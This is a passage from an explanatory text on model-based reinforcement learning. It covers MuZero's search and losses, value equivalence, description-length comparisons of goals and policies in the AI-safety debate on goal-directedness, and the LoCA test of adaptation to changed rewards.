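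Suppose the policy gives actions A, B and C probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%. For simplicity, suppose also that every simulation through A returns 0.4, every one through B returns 0.6 and every one through C returns 0.2. All three actions start with a score of zero, so we break the tie by sending the first simulation through A, the most probable action.

The first four simulations all choose A, because the policy favours it and the search has found no value for the others yet. The next six choose B, which turns out to be better, and the eleventh returns to A. The scores are then:

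- A, after five visits: 0.4 + 1.25 × 0.5 × √11 / 6 ≈ 0.75
- B, after six visits: 0.6 + 1.25 × 0.3 × √11 / 7 ≈ 0.78
- C, after no visits: 0 + 1.25 × 0.2 × √11 / 1 ≈ 0.83

The twelfth simulation therefore tries C and finds only 0.2. After 20 simulations the counts are as follows.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy's initial probability | 50% | 30% | 20% |
| Value found by search | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
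| Visits | 7 | 11 | 2 |
| New training target | 35% | 55% | 10% |

The agent picks its real action according to the visit counts. Early in training on Atari games, MuZero chooses actions in proportion to their counts, which would give B a 55% chance here. Late in training, it chooses in proportion to the fourth power of the counts, which would raise B's chance to 86%.

The visit shares are also the policy's new target. Search improves the policy in the sense that an agent following the new probabilities could expect a value of 0.49, compared with 0.42 for one following the old ones. The loss used to move the policy towards the target is −Σ π(*a*) ln *p*(*a*), where π is the target and *p* is the network's output. It is 1.07 for the old probabilities and would be 0.93 if the network matched the target exactly. The next search from this position would start with a policy that already favours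 B.

The improvement depends on the values being right. If the model had overrated B, the same calculation would still have raised B's probability, so a policy can learn to exploit the model's errors through search, as it can through imagined rollouts.

### Training the network

MuZero trains all three functions together. It takes a stretch of recorded play, starts the model at one of the recorded situations, and feeds it the next five actions that the agent really took. At each step, the loss compares the model's predictions with what happened:

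$$\text{loss} = \sum_{k=0}^{5}\left(E^{\,k}_{\text{reward}} + E^{\,k}_{\text{value}} + E^{\,k}_{\text{policy}}\right) + c\,\|\theta\|^2$$

Each *E* measures how far a prediction at imagined step *k* is from its target. The reward target is the observed reward, and the policy target is the share of visits the search gave each action at that moment. The value target in board games is the final result. In Atari, it is ten steps of real rewards plus the search's estimate of what comes after. The last term keeps the network's weights small.

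MuZero matched AlphaZero at chess and shogi and slightly surpassed it at Go. In Atari, it beat the best earlier model-free agent in 42 of 57 games. EfficientZero, the agent that outperformed DreamerV3 with two hours of play per game, is based on MuZero. But in the exploration game *Montezuma's Revenge*, MuZero scored 0, while human testers scored about 4,750. This is probably because a search can't favour the path to a distant reward if neither the reward model nor the value function has learned anything about it.

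Schrittwieser and colleagues also tested whether the search was responsible for the gains. In *Ms. Pac-Man*, they kept the network's size and the amount of training the same but replaced MuZero's objective with Q-learning. The Q-learning agent learned more slowly and ended with a much lower score. A version of MuZero that ran only six simulations per move still learned an effective policy, although the game has eight actions and six simulations can't try them all.

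After training, MuZero played Atari well even with a single simulation, which amounts to following the policy alone. The policy had apparently learned much of what search added earlier in training. In Go, longer searches kept improving play, even at ten seconds per move, about a hundred times as long as in training. How much a trained agent still needs its model can therefore vary widely, even when the algorithm is the same.

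### Value equivalence

MuZero's loss has no term for predicting observations, so two situations that look different may share a hidden state if the same rewards, values and search results follow. DreamerV3, in contrast, learns its latent state mostly by reconstructing what the agent sees.

Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, made precise what such a model has to get right. Their definition uses the Bellman update, which replaces the value of a state with the expected next reward plus the discounted value of the next state:

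$$\mathcal{T}_\pi[v](s) = \mathbb{E}_{A \sim \pi,\; S' \sim p}\left[\,r(s,A) + \gamma\, v(S')\,\right]$$

Repeating this update from any starting function *v* leads to the true value function of the policy π. A learned model has its own version, with predicted rewards and transitions in place of the real ones. The model is value equivalent to the environment, for a set of policies Π and a set of functions *V*, if both give the same updates:

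$$\mathcal{T}_\pi v = \tilde{\mathcal{T}}_\pi v \quad \text{for all } \pi \in \Pi \text{ and all } v \in V$$

A lift stops at the first or third floor with equal probability, and a value function gives the three floors values of 2, 3 and 4. A model in which the lift always stops at the second floor is wrong about every ride. If the ride itself has no reward, the update is 3γ with either the real lift or the model, so the model is value equivalent for this function. A second function gives the floors values of 0, 1 and 10. The update is then 5γ with the real lift but γ with the model, so the model is not value equivalent for the second function.

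Each additional policy or function can rule out more models. In an environment with ten states, two actions and known rewards, a model has 180 free transition probabilities. If it has to be right for two independent policies and five independent functions, the set of acceptable models has at most 100 dimensions. With ten such functions, only the true model is left.

A designer may prefer a small set of policies and functions because it allows a simpler model. Grimm and colleagues compared value-equivalent models with models trained to predict transitions, on small tasks such as catching a falling object and balancing a pole. The value-equivalent models led to better policies, especially when they had little capacity. Models trained to predict transitions use capacity on details that never affect a decision.

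### Accurate for whose policy?

In *Proper Value Equivalence*, Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2021) weakened the condition further, requiring only that each policy in the set have the same value function in the model as in the environment. Many models can meet this requirement even when the set contains every policy, and planning in any of them yields a policy that is optimal in the environment. If part of the state, such as the background of an image, doesn't affect value, the model may predict anything for it. One model that met the requirement represented a building with four rooms and included diagonal moves that the real building didn't allow, but these errors balanced out, so every policy still had the right value.

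A MuZero-style model can therefore be perfect for planning and still describe its world poorly. However, the guarantee only partly covers MuZero. With some simplifications and a smoothness assumption, Grimm and colleagues prove that a small MuZero loss implies nearly correct values for the agent's current policy. Optimal planning requires correct values for all policies that choose a definite action in each state. If the best policy is not among those with correct values, the model's estimate of its value may be too low and the agent may never choose it.

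They tried to narrow this gap by storing earlier policies with their value functions and training the model on those as well. The change brought a small but significant improvement across 57 Atari games.

MuZero seems to depend heavily on its search staying close to its policy. In *On the Role of Planning in Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues (2020) replaced the tree search in trained agents with breadth-first search, which tries every action regardless of the probability the policy assigns it, and performance collapsed. In the box-pushing puzzle *Sokoban*, which has five actions, a search that tried each action once and took the one with the highest value did much worse than the policy alone.

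The collapse also occurred when the search used a perfect simulator instead of the learned model, so errors in the learned model can't be the whole explanation. Hamrick and colleagues attribute the collapse to the value function, which is probably less accurate after actions the agent rarely takes. MuZero's usual search largely avoids those actions because the policy gives them low probabilities. Also training the model to reconstruct observations made it slightly more accurate but didn't change the overall pattern of results.

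### Two ways the loss can choose the wrong model

Value equivalence describes what a good model would be, but training has to find one from data by minimising a loss. Jiang gives two counterexamples for a simplified "MuZero loss" that keeps the reward predictions over several steps and drops the value and policy terms. This loss compares the rewards the model predicts for a recorded sequence of actions with the recorded rewards, without checking the predicted states.

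The counterexample for stochastic environments has two steps. Whatever the agent does first, it lands in room A or room C with equal probability. In A, turning left gives a reward of 1 and turning right gives 0. In C, the rewards are reversed. A wrong model predicts that the agent always lands in a room B, where both turns give a reward of 0.5.

The true model samples the wrong room half the time, and its reward prediction is then off by 1, for an average squared error of 0.5. The wrong model is always off by 0.5, for a squared error of 0.25, so it has the lower loss however much data there is. An agent that looks at the room before turning can earn 1 every time, but the wrong model predicts a reward of 0.5 for this policy. An agent planning with this model would therefore choose a guaranteed 0.75 over the rooms. MuZero's dynamics function can make a similar error, since it predicts a single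 hidden state for each action and can't represent a coin toss.

In a deterministic environment the true model minimises the loss, but finding it may take an enormous amount of data. Suppose the agent makes 20 turns, each left or right, and gets a reward of 1 if the last turn is left and nothing if it is right. A wrong model predicts the same rewards, except that it predicts a reward of 100 for 20 right turns in a row. If the recorded turns are random, that sequence occurs about once in a million runs, and the two models have the same loss on any data that doesn't include it. An agent that plans with the wrong model will turn right 20 times and get no reward.

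A model that learned to predict transitions would avoid this mistake with far less data, because in the recordings earlier turns make no difference to where the agent ends up. An agent that keeps collecting experience would also soon try the 20 right turns and correct its model, so the danger is greater for agents that learn from a fixed set of recordings. Jiang adds that the loss may be sound in more structured problems, such as linear systems with Gaussian noise.

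### When does planning help?

MuZero uses search for several purposes, which Hamrick and colleagues studied separately by training variants of the agent on eight tasks: three video games, some similar to Pac-Man; Sokoban; Go on a small board; and control of three simulated bodies. They ran each variant ten times per task and rescaled the scores so that an untrained policy scored 0% and the full MuZero scored 100%.

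| What the agent used deep search for | Median score |
|---|---|
| Nothing (it looked one step ahead to compute training targets) | 46.7% |
| Training targets | 68.5% |
| Choosing actions during training | 66.7% |
| Training targets and choosing actions during training | 90.3% |
| All of these, and choosing actions in the final test | 100% |

Most of the benefit of search came during learning, when it gave the policy better targets and led the agent to more useful situations to learn from. Searching at test time made little difference in most tasks, although it was crucial in Go and in Acrobot, where the agent must swing up a two-part pendulum.

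The search rarely had to be deep. When Hamrick and colleagues limited it to two steps but kept the number of simulations the same, the agents still learned reasonable policies, even in Sokoban and Go. More simulations during training generally helped, but too many hurt performance in several tasks. At test time, increasing the number to 625 lowered performance by a median of 4.7 percentage points from its usual level, possibly because model errors compounded. Using a perfect simulator improved on the learned model's usual performance by a median of only about two points.

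In one study, searching a learned model did little to help agents cope with new situations, although the ability to do so through planning is a common argument for world models. The study trained agents on 5, 10 or 100 mazes of a simplified Pac-Man game and then tested them in unfamiliar ones. Searching the learned model improved performance very slightly with up to 125 simulations, and performance fell sharply beyond that. Searching with a perfect simulator gave larger gains, especially for agents that had seen few mazes, but even these agents performed far worse than if they had trained on the test mazes.

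The simulator results are more informative. A search that looks a few steps ahead still relies on the value function to evaluate everything beyond those steps, and on the policy to guide the search. A correct model of the next few steps can therefore only partly make up for a value function and policy that are wrong about a new maze, and the agent may not need the model if they are right. Hamrick and colleagues note that their tasks may not require much reasoning, and that most were deterministic and showed the agent nearly everything relevant, so planning could matter more in other tasks.

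### Planning with continuous actions

TD-MPC2, an alternative to DreamerV3 on the simulated robot tasks, also uses both a policy and a planner. A robot's actions are continuous numbers, so a search can't give each one a branch. Instead, TD-MPC2 draws hundreds of three-step action sequences, some from its policy, and simulates each in its latent model. It scores a sequence by its predicted rewards plus the estimated value of the last state. It then draws new sequences close to the best ones and repeats the process a few times. Finally, it carries out the first action and plans again from the new state.

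MuZero's policy learns to imitate the search, while TD-MPC2's policy learns to choose actions that the value function scores highly. TD-MPC2's planner affects the policy only indirectly, through the experience that the agent collects. Both agents' models have to predict rewards and values. TD-MPC2's model also has to predict the next latent state, though it doesn't reconstruct observations.

In Hafner and colleagues' robot tests, planning at the moment of acting gave TD-MPC2 no overall advantage over DreamerV3.

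## When is a behaviour simple, and when is a goal simple?

One way to choose between describing an agent by its behaviour and by a goal is to count the bits each description needs.

The standard measure is Kolmogorov complexity, *K*, the length of the shortest program that outputs a description of the object. This length depends on the programming language. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, point out that for any object, one could design a language in which its program is one character long. The shortest program lengths in two languages differ by at most a constant, the length of a translator between them, but that constant can be arbitrarily large. A difference of a few bits therefore means little, but the comparison becomes informative when one description keeps growing and the other doesn't.

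### A maze in bits

In a maze of 20 by 20 cells with an exit in one of them, a policy is a table that lists one of four moves for each cell. Each move takes 2 bits, so the table takes 800 bits.

Naming the exit cell takes only 9 bits, since 2<sup>9</sup> = 512 is enough to number 400 cells. But to determine the moves, we also need a planner, which finds the shortest path, and a model of the maze. Suppose the planner is a program of 1,000 bits. The maze has 760 pairs of adjacent cells, and each pair may have a wall between them, so the model takes another 760 bits.

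Now suppose the agent has to solve 50 mazes of this size, with the exit always in the same cell.

| Description | One maze | 50 mazes |
|---|---|---|
| Table of moves | 800 bits | 40,000 bits |
| Exit, planner and maps | 1,769 bits | 39,009 bits |
| Exit and planner, if the maps are already known | 1,009 bits | 1,009 bits |

The same goal and planner work for every maze. If we already know the maps, describing the agent by its goal is shorter than describing its behaviour once there are two mazes. If the description must include the maps, the goal-based description is shorter only once there are 26 mazes, and with 50 mazes it is still less than 3% shorter.

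The saving is small because the table of best moves and the map contain much the same information. In a maze without loops, every passage is the best move from one of the two cells it joins, so the table reveals the entire map. A goal is a much shorter description only for someone who already has a description of the environment. This is often the case, since a person watching a robot can usually see the room, and a model-based agent has a world model.

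Goals can also be long. A reward function that assigns an unrelated 8-bit number to every cell takes 3,200 bits, four times as many as the table, and each new maze needs another 3,200 bits. The exit goal is short because a single instruction, "reward the exit", works in any maze where the exit is marked.

Errors do more damage in a short description. Nine wrong bits in the table affect at most nine moves, but nine wrong bits in the goal can specify the wrong exit. In a maze without loops, this changes the best move in every cell on the path between the two exits, perhaps more than a hundred cells, and it does so in all 50 mazes.

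### Rules that need no goal

The rule "always go right" takes 2 bits to specify the move and a few more to apply it everywhere, however many mazes there are. The goal of reaching the right-hand edge doesn't predict the agent's behaviour, because a planner with this goal would walk around the first wall, while the agent keeps pushing against it. No equally short description of an outcome predicts what the agent does.

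The right-hand rule from the discussion of *Goal-directed = Model-based RL?* is a less clear case. At each cell, the agent tries to turn right, then to go straight, then to turn left, and finally to turn back. Four directions have 24 possible orders, so 5 bits are enough to pick out this one. The agent also needs 2 bits of memory for the direction it is facing. In a maze without loops, the goal "reach the exit" correctly predicts how every run ends, but it doesn't predict the steps, because the agent walks into dead ends that a planner with a map would avoid.

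If some of an agent's moves don't fit a goal, we can list them as exceptions, each of which takes 9 bits for the cell and 2 for the move. If we already have the map and the planner, a goal with *k* exceptions takes 9 + 11*k* bits, which is less than 800 for up to 71 exceptions. So a goal can be the shorter description of an agent even if the agent departs from it in more than a sixth of the cells.

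*Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior*, a reply to an essay by Rohin Shah, defines a system as goal-directed if the shortest program that predicts its behaviour does so by modelling it as maximising expected utility. Its example is a robot that only twitches. One program predicts the robot by printing "twitch" over and over. Another models the whole world and selects whatever maximises a utility function, a score for outcomes, that gives 1 to the actual consequences of the twitching and 0 to everything else. The second program is longer and no more accurate, so the robot is not goal-directed under this definition.

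This definition partly closes a gap in Shah's criterion, which had no principled way to exclude the "goal" of following a table. Such a goal makes the description longer without improving the predictions. Shah replied that the idea was close to his own but that, as an argument about danger, it would also apply to laptops, because many people's best available model of a laptop is that it is pursuing some goal. His objection applies mainly to another version of the definition in the same essay, which depends on what model is most useful to a particular observer. The shortest program doesn't depend on what the observer knows about laptops. But finding it may require working out the system's behaviour first, and another reader objected that we could then check directly for whatever behaviour worried us.

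### Two bounds

How far apart can the two lengths be? For an upper bound on the policy, we write a program with three parts: the environment's transitions *M*, the reward function *R*, and a planner that computes the best policy and settles ties by a fixed rule. The program outputs an optimal policy π\*, so the shortest program for that policy can't be longer:

$$K(\pi^*) \le K(M) + K(R) + c$$

The constant *c* is the length of the planner. The argument holds for any environment in which a program can compute an optimal policy, however slowly.

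The other bound starts from a policy and constructs a reward. For any policy π that picks a definite action in each state, let

$$R_\pi(s,a) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } a = \pi(s) \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

An agent that follows π earns 1 at every step, which is the most it can earn, and loses something with any other action. So π is the only optimal policy for this reward. A program for *R*<sub>π</sub> only has to run the program for π and compare the result with *a*, which gives

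$$K(R_\pi) \le K(\pi) + c'$$

Armstrong and Mindermann use this reward in their proof that simplicity can't identify the true pair of planner and reward behind a policy. Such a reward can be constructed for any behaviour. AI Impacts' *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* gives the example of a creature that twitches on the ground. The creature perfectly maximises a function that returns 1 for whatever it actually does.

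We can combine the bounds. Let *R*<sub>min</sub> be the simplest reward for which π is the only optimal policy. (Without the word "only", a reward of zero everywhere would do for every policy.) Then

$$K(R_{\min}) - c' \;\le\; K(\pi) \;\le\; K(M) + K(R_{\min}) + c$$

The simplest reward that a policy optimises never takes many more bits to describe than the policy itself. The policy takes more bits than the reward by at most the number needed to describe the environment and the planner. A behaviour that is hard to describe can therefore come from optimising a reward that is easy to describe only if the environment is complicated, in which case the extra bits in the policy come from the environment.

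### Computing time and new environments

Kolmogorov complexity counts program length but not computing time, so a policy that perfectly pursues a simple goal in a simple environment also counts as simple. That seems wrong for chess. A small program can contain the rules, the goal of checkmate and a minimax search, but running it to the end of every line of play would take longer than the age of the universe.

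Suppose a chess program's reward function takes 100 bytes, the code that trains it takes 50,000 bytes, and the finished network takes a billion bytes. The network's Kolmogorov complexity is then at most about 50,000 bytes, plus any random numbers used in training, because rerunning the code with the same numbers would reproduce the network. But someone who has to move within a minute still needs the billion-byte network, because the training can't be repeated in that time.

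Armstrong and Mindermann consider two measures that count computing time as well as program length. One adds the logarithm of the number of computing steps to the length of the program, and the other adds the number of steps itself. If the planner takes 1,600 steps to search the 400-cell maze, its 1,009-bit description rises to about 1,020 bits by the first measure and 2,609 by the second. Both are far below the 40,000 bits of the table for 50 mazes. A chess search of 10<sup>44</sup> steps would add only 146 bits by the first measure, but 10<sup>44</sup> by the second. Whether perfect chess has a short description therefore depends almost entirely on how the measure weights computing time.

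Penalising computation time doesn't eliminate the constructed reward *R*<sub>π</sub>. Armstrong and Mindermann show that a planner with access to the reward function's code can recognise its form, run the policy once and take the action it outputs. This is faster than the obvious method, which is to run the policy once for each possible action and see which action earns 1. With this shortcut, the reward is about as short and as fast as the policy.

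A new environment reveals the difference between *R*<sub>π</sub> and the goal of reaching the exit. If π is a table for the old maze, *R*<sub>π</sub> gives no prediction for a new one. If π is "always go right", *R*<sub>π</sub> predicts that the agent goes right, which we already knew from the rule. The exit goal gives new predictions once we have the new map. *R*<sub>π</sub> also ranks actions rather than their outcomes, which is another reason not to call it a goal.

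### Simple goals that need complicated policies

A policy network has to produce each action in one pass, with a fixed amount of computation. Several theorems show that even a simple model and reward can require behaviour that a network of reasonable size cannot compute.

Dong, Luo and Ma (2019), in *On the Expressivity of Neural Networks for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, constructed an environment whose state is a single number between 0 and 1, written here in binary. Both actions double the number and drop the whole part, which moves every digit one place to the left. The second action also adds 2<sup>−*H*</sup>, where *H* = 1/(1 − γ) is the horizon. The agent receives a reward of 1 whenever the first digit is 1, minus a small penalty for taking the second action. The agent does better by turning a zero into a one long before that digit reaches the front, and the best policy is to take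 the second action exactly when digit *H* + 1 is zero.

This rule fits into one sentence, but it can be complicated to represent as a neural network. As a function of the state, it can switch from one action to the other 2<sup>*H*+1</sup> times, about two million for γ = 0.95. Dong and colleagues prove that any piecewise linear policy that earns at least 92% of the best return needs exponentially many pieces as the horizon grows, so a standard network with a fixed number of layers must be exponentially wide. Deeper networks may not need to be so wide, since the number of pieces can grow exponentially with depth.

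Dong and colleagues also trained agents, including the model-based MBPO, in such environments. The agents failed to reach the best return even with plenty of data. Planning with the model solved the problem, because the agent can compute each action by search when it is needed and doesn't have to store the whole policy. Some randomly generated environments had similarly complicated value functions, so the gap is not limited to one contrived example.

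In *Rethinking Model-based, Policy-based, and Value-based Reinforcement Learning*, Feng and Zhong (2023) describe an environment where the agent sees a logical formula and can give up immediately for a guaranteed reward of 0.5. Otherwise it sets the formula's variables to true or false, one at a time, and earns 1 if the formula comes out true. The model only has to record each choice and the reward function only has to check the formula, so small circuits of constant depth can compute both. But the right first move depends on whether any setting of the variables makes the formula true. With 50 variables there are about 10<sup>15</sup> settings, and the problem is NP-complete, so no known method solves every case efficiently. If standard conjectures in complexity theory hold, no network with a fixed number of layers and a reasonable width can represent the optimal policy.

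*A Note on the Representational Incompatibility of Function Approximation and Factored Dynamics*, by Allender, Arora and colleagues, describes environments in which the agent has to convince a simple checker that asks random questions. Each part of the next state depends on only a few parts of the current one, and the reward is a linear function of the state. Under another widely believed conjecture, no circuit of reasonable size computes a policy for these environments whose return comes within even a polynomial factor of the best. The upper bound on *K*(π\*) still holds, so a short program for the optimal policy exists, but it takes far too long to run.

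Zhu, Huang and Russell (2024), in *On Representation Complexity of Model-based and Model-free Reinforcement Learning*, proved that a similar gap can exist between simple models and complicated value functions. Feng and Zhong, who cite an earlier version, note that ordinary networks with a fixed number of layers can represent the value functions in that example, so the result is weaker evidence about deep reinforcement learning.

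These environments are all worst cases, and the order can differ elsewhere. In another of Feng and Zhong's examples, the agent evaluates a logic circuit gate by gate. A simple policy is optimal, but predicting whether it will earn the reward is hard. Dong and colleagues point out that the model can also be the complicated part, if much of the state has no effect on reward. A robot driving down an empty corridor past a television can follow a very short rule, but a complete model of the corridor would have to predict what the television shows.

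### Is simplicity a reason to prefer a policy?

We usually prefer simple hypotheses to complicated ones that fit the data equally well. AI safety researchers have debated whether there is a similar reason to prefer simple policies. The usual justification for preferring simple hypotheses is that probabilities must add up to 1, so not every hypothesis can be likely, and the limited supply of short descriptions goes to the likely ones. This doesn't apply to policies, because their returns don't have to add up to a fixed total. If one route through a maze turns out to be better than we thought, the others don't become worse. Two policies with the same return are equally good, even if one is a simple rule and the other is a huge table.

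An agent may have a simple policy because it considers simple environments more likely. If it picks the best policy for an environment it believes in, that policy will tend to be simple because of the upper bound above, even if the agent has no separate preference for simplicity.

Another answer is based on the fact that agents choose policies using noisy estimates of their returns. Suppose the 1,024 policies that can be described in 10 bits are all equally good, and each estimate has a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1. The policy that looks best is then overrated by at most √(2 ln 1,024) ≈ 3.7 on average. For 100-bit descriptions, the limit is 11.8. Restricting the choice to short descriptions therefore makes the estimate for the apparent winner more trustworthy. This seems the most relevant answer for agents that optimise in a world model, although the calculation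 treats errors as noise and a model's errors are systematic.

There are also practical reasons to prefer simple policies. If a problem has no simple solution, we may be unable to find any solution, so we lose little by looking for a simple one. A simple policy is also easier for other agents to predict, which helps if they need to cooperate with it. Some people instead treat an agent's own actions as one more thing to predict, so the preference for simple hypotheses automatically applies to actions too. Sceptics reply that this assumes the preference it was supposed to justify.

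One participant pointed out that popular reinforcement learning algorithms such as A3C, PPO and SAC, like DreamerV3, give the policy an entropy bonus, which rewards varied actions, not simple policies. This corrected the debate's initial assumption that reinforcement learning already favours simple policies in the way that other machine learning favours simple predictions. In the maze, "always go right" has zero entropy and "pick a move at random" has the maximum of 2 bits, yet both are very short. A policy with slightly different odds in each cell has almost as much entropy as the random one, but needs a long table.

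MuZero's penalty on large weights is closer to a preference for simplicity, but it still applies to a network that learns to predict, in this case the results of searches. Small weights are also not the same as a short description.

### Rewarding compressible behaviour

Saanum, Éltető and colleagues (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning with Simple Sequence Priors*, tested agents that are rewarded for simple behaviour. Their two agents are model-free and extend SAC. LZ-SAC receives a penalty for each action, based on how many extra bits the compression program LZ4 needs to store it after the preceding actions. SPAC receives a bonus for actions that a transformer can predict from the preceding ones.

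Whether a behaviour counts as simple depends on whether we measure single actions or sequences. In a small navigation task, the shortest path alternated between up and right. The plain SAC agent wandered among several paths. An agent that favoured frequently used actions went all the way up and then all the way right. The two agents with the new bonuses preferred the alternating path, because a repeated pattern compresses well.

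Saanum and colleagues then trained the agents on eight simulated control tasks, such as walking and swimming, with five runs for each. LZ-SAC learned faster than SAC and two other agents on most tasks, and at worst it matched SAC. Its advantage disappeared when the researchers rounded the actions so coarsely that every sequence looked the same, or so finely that none was compressible. This is evidence that compression caused the improvement.

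SPAC found simpler solutions, for example by sending a constant signal to one of the joints. In five of the eight tasks it earned the most return per bit of information in its actions. But on the hopping, running and walking tasks its return was about three quarters of LZ-SAC's. Too strong or too flexible a preference for simplicity can evidently reduce return.

Most of these tasks reward periodic movement, and Saanum and colleagues don't expect the same gain in general. Their bonus also measures the complexity of action sequences, which can differ from the complexity of the rule that produces them. For example, an agent that takes the shortest path through an irregular maze has a simple goal but makes an irregular sequence of turns. The experiments support a preference for regular behaviour in some tasks, but we can't infer from them whether the agents have simple goals.

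Stefansson and Johansson (2021) studied the Kolmogorov complexity of the policy itself in small deterministic problems. They proved that dynamic programming, which constructs the best policy one step at a time, can't find the best trade-off between performance and complexity. How much a move adds to the policy's complexity depends on whether it fits the pattern of the other moves, so it can't be calculated for each move separately. Their algorithms did find low-complexity policies for a mobile robot in a simple navigation task.

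### Do the model and reward push a policy towards a simple goal?

Simplicity of behaviour and simplicity of goals may belong to different parts of a model-based agent. The policy network can hold simple rules such as "always go right", while the world model and the reward push the policy towards whatever a simple goal requires, even if the resulting behaviour is complicated. No theorem establishes this claim as a whole, and some steps in the argument for it are much better supported than others.

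| Step | Status |
|---|---|
| A policy network can represent a rule such as "always go right" | Proved: a network with a constant output is enough |
| A simple goal in a simple environment has an optimal policy with a short description | Proved, if computing time is free |
| Training moves the policy towards higher imagined returns | Built into the loss, and measured in agents such as DreamerV3 |
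| The policy network can hold what the goal requires | Disproved for some constructed environments, given a limited network; open for most ordinary tasks |
| Between a rule and a goal that earn the same return, training favours the shorter one | Conjecture |
| The trained policy still serves the goal in new environments | Conjecture, which has to be tested for each agent |

Suppose an agent trains on 100 mazes and gets a reward of 1 for reaching the exit. In 95 of them, a clear corridor runs rightward to the exit, and in the other five a wall blocks the corridor. The rule "always go right" earns 0.95 on average. It already earns the full reward in the clear mazes, so the agent can't increase its return there by abandoning it. In the blocked mazes, any change that takes the agent past the wall increases its imagined return, whether or not the change involves a goal.

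A patch to the rule takes 18 bits: 7 to specify the maze, 9 for the cell and 2 for the new move. The exit goal with its planner takes 1,009 bits. If training favoured the shortest description, it would favour the patched rule until the rule needed about 56 patches, and the goal after that. So a simple goal becomes the better explanation when the environments are varied enough that the exceptions take many bits to describe. With only a few blocked mazes, an agent could earn the full return and still be following a patched rule.

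The comparison changes if the agent searches when it acts. MuZero and TD-MPC2 already have a planner in their code, so a short goal in the reward model can determine many actions without each one being stored separately. DreamerV3's policy acts without searching, so its network must either store the results of training or do something like a search internally. The argument for simple goals is therefore stronger for agents that keep searching, although search helped MuZero very little in unfamiliar mazes.

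Reward pushes a model-free agent's policy in the same direction, using real returns. A world model can add practice in situations that real experience covers poorly, such as a corridor blocked by a wall that the agent has seen but rarely entered. If the model predicts those situations correctly, a rule that fails there loses imagined return before the agent reaches the real wall. If the model wrongly lets the agent pass through the wall, the rule "always go right" keeps its full imagined return, so the imagined practice doesn't push the policy to change.

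## Does the agent change course when the reward changes?

Lowering the reward in one box of the three-junction maze distinguished the goal-directed rat from the rat with a habit. After such a change, a planner with a sound world model should behave differently even in places it hasn't revisited since the reward changed, whereas an agent acting from habit should behave there as it did before. Neuroscientists use such tests on rodents and people.

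Van Seijen, Nekoei and colleagues (2020), in *The LoCA Regret*, turned the idea into a test for reinforcement learning agents, the Local Change Adaptation (LoCA) setup. Researchers usually judge model-based agents by how much experience they need to learn a single task, but this measure also reflects strengths other than planning. In one comparison, a model-free agent learned a task about as fast as a planning agent whose state description contained irrelevant information, while the LoCA test completely distinguished the two.

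### How the test works

The environment has two end states, T1 and T2, on opposite sides. At first T1 gives a reward of 4 and T2 a reward of 2, and there is no reward anywhere else. Around T1 lies a small zone with a one-way boundary. An agent that starts inside the zone can't leave it, so it never sees anything beyond T1's surroundings. The test has three phases:

1. The agent trains from starting points all over the environment until it has learned the task.
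2. The reward at T1 drops to 1. The agent trains only from starting points inside the zone, and nothing except the lower reward signals the change.
3. The agent trains from all over the environment again, with T1 still worth 1.

The simplest version is a 25 by 4 grid with a discount factor of 0.97, so a reward loses half its value over about 23 steps (0.97<sup>23</sup> ≈ 0.5). In phase 1, T1 is therefore the better destination except from the very few cells that are at least 23 steps further from it than from T2. After the cut, the same calculation favours T2 from almost every cell outside the zone, so changing one reward reverses the best action nearly everywhere.

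Van Seijen and colleagues measured agents during phase 3. At regular intervals they paused learning, started the agent roughly midway between T1 and T2, and recorded the fraction *f<sub>i</sub>* of runs that reached T2 in time. With Δ training steps between measurements, the agent's score is

$$\text{LoCA regret} = \sum_i (1 - f_i)\,\Delta$$

An ideal planner has a regret of 0, because it has already changed course when phase 3 begins. An agent that fails every run for the first 5,000 steps and none afterwards has a regret of 5,000. The table compares several methods in the grid. Sarsa is a model-free method related to Q-learning.

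| Method | Regret when learning the changed task from scratch | LoCA regret |
|---|---|---|
| Model with full planning at every step | 7,290 | 0 |
| The same, with model learning slowed tenfold | 78,790 | 0 |
| Model with a planning update for the current state only | 10,250 | 1,720 |
| Sarsa | 30,090 | 14,920 |
| Q-learning | 68,250 | 39,520 |

The slowed planner needed far more experience than Sarsa to learn from scratch, yet it adapted perfectly when the reward changed, so learning quickly and adapting to a new reward are evidently separate abilities.

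In *Towards Evaluating Adaptivity of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods* (2022), Wan, Rahimi-Kalahroudi and colleagues simplified the test. They pointed out that in phase 3 the agent sees the whole environment again, so any learner can improve, with or without a model. The size of a regret above zero therefore reveals little about planning. Their version classifies an agent as adaptive or not by comparing its average return with the best possible one. The agent is adaptive if it comes close to the best return in both phase 1 and phase 2. If it never masters phase 1, the test doesn't classify it.

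### MuZero on a hill

Van Seijen and colleagues tested MuZero on Mountain Car, a classic task in which a weak car has to rock back and forth to climb a hill. T1 was the top of the hill, and T2 was the bottom, with the car almost still. Near the top, every action pushed the car to the right, which created the one-way zone.

The best version of MuZero had a LoCA regret of 2,240 steps, compared with 7,300 for Sarsa. Its regret was 15,210 when it learned the changed task from scratch, so it retained something useful from the earlier phases. But it didn't fully adapt, even though the task's state consists of only two numbers, position and velocity. Increasing the number of search simulations from 50 to 100 made little difference. Training the model to predict five steps instead of three made learning from scratch faster but didn't improve adaptation.

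Because the measure was later criticised, the safest conclusion is that MuZero's regret was clearly above zero. Calling it "three times as model-based as Sarsa" would read too much into the numbers. The researchers used an independent implementation of MuZero, not DeepMind's own. They also tested PlaNet, an early relative of Dreamer, but it got no score because it couldn't solve the task.

### Three planners, one of which adapts

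To find out why an agent with a model would fail, Wan and colleagues used the 25-by-4 grid, where they could store a model in a table and check every entry. They made the grid less predictable by giving each move a 25% chance of going in a random direction. Three planners each learned a model and made one planning update per real step. All three learned the original task about equally well.

| What the model predicts | Which state's value each planning update corrects | Adapts in phase 2? |
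|---|---|---|
| One step ahead | A random state | Yes |
| One step ahead | The agent's current state | No |
| Two steps ahead | A random state | No |

The planner that updates only its current state spends phase 2 inside the zone, so it never revises the values outside. If the zone begins five steps from T1 and we ignore the random moves, the cell just outside keeps its old value of about 3.4, while the values inside have fallen to 1 or less. This suggests that the agent walks up to the boundary, turns back because the next cell is worth less than the one behind, then turns round again because the values outside the zone still rise towards T1.

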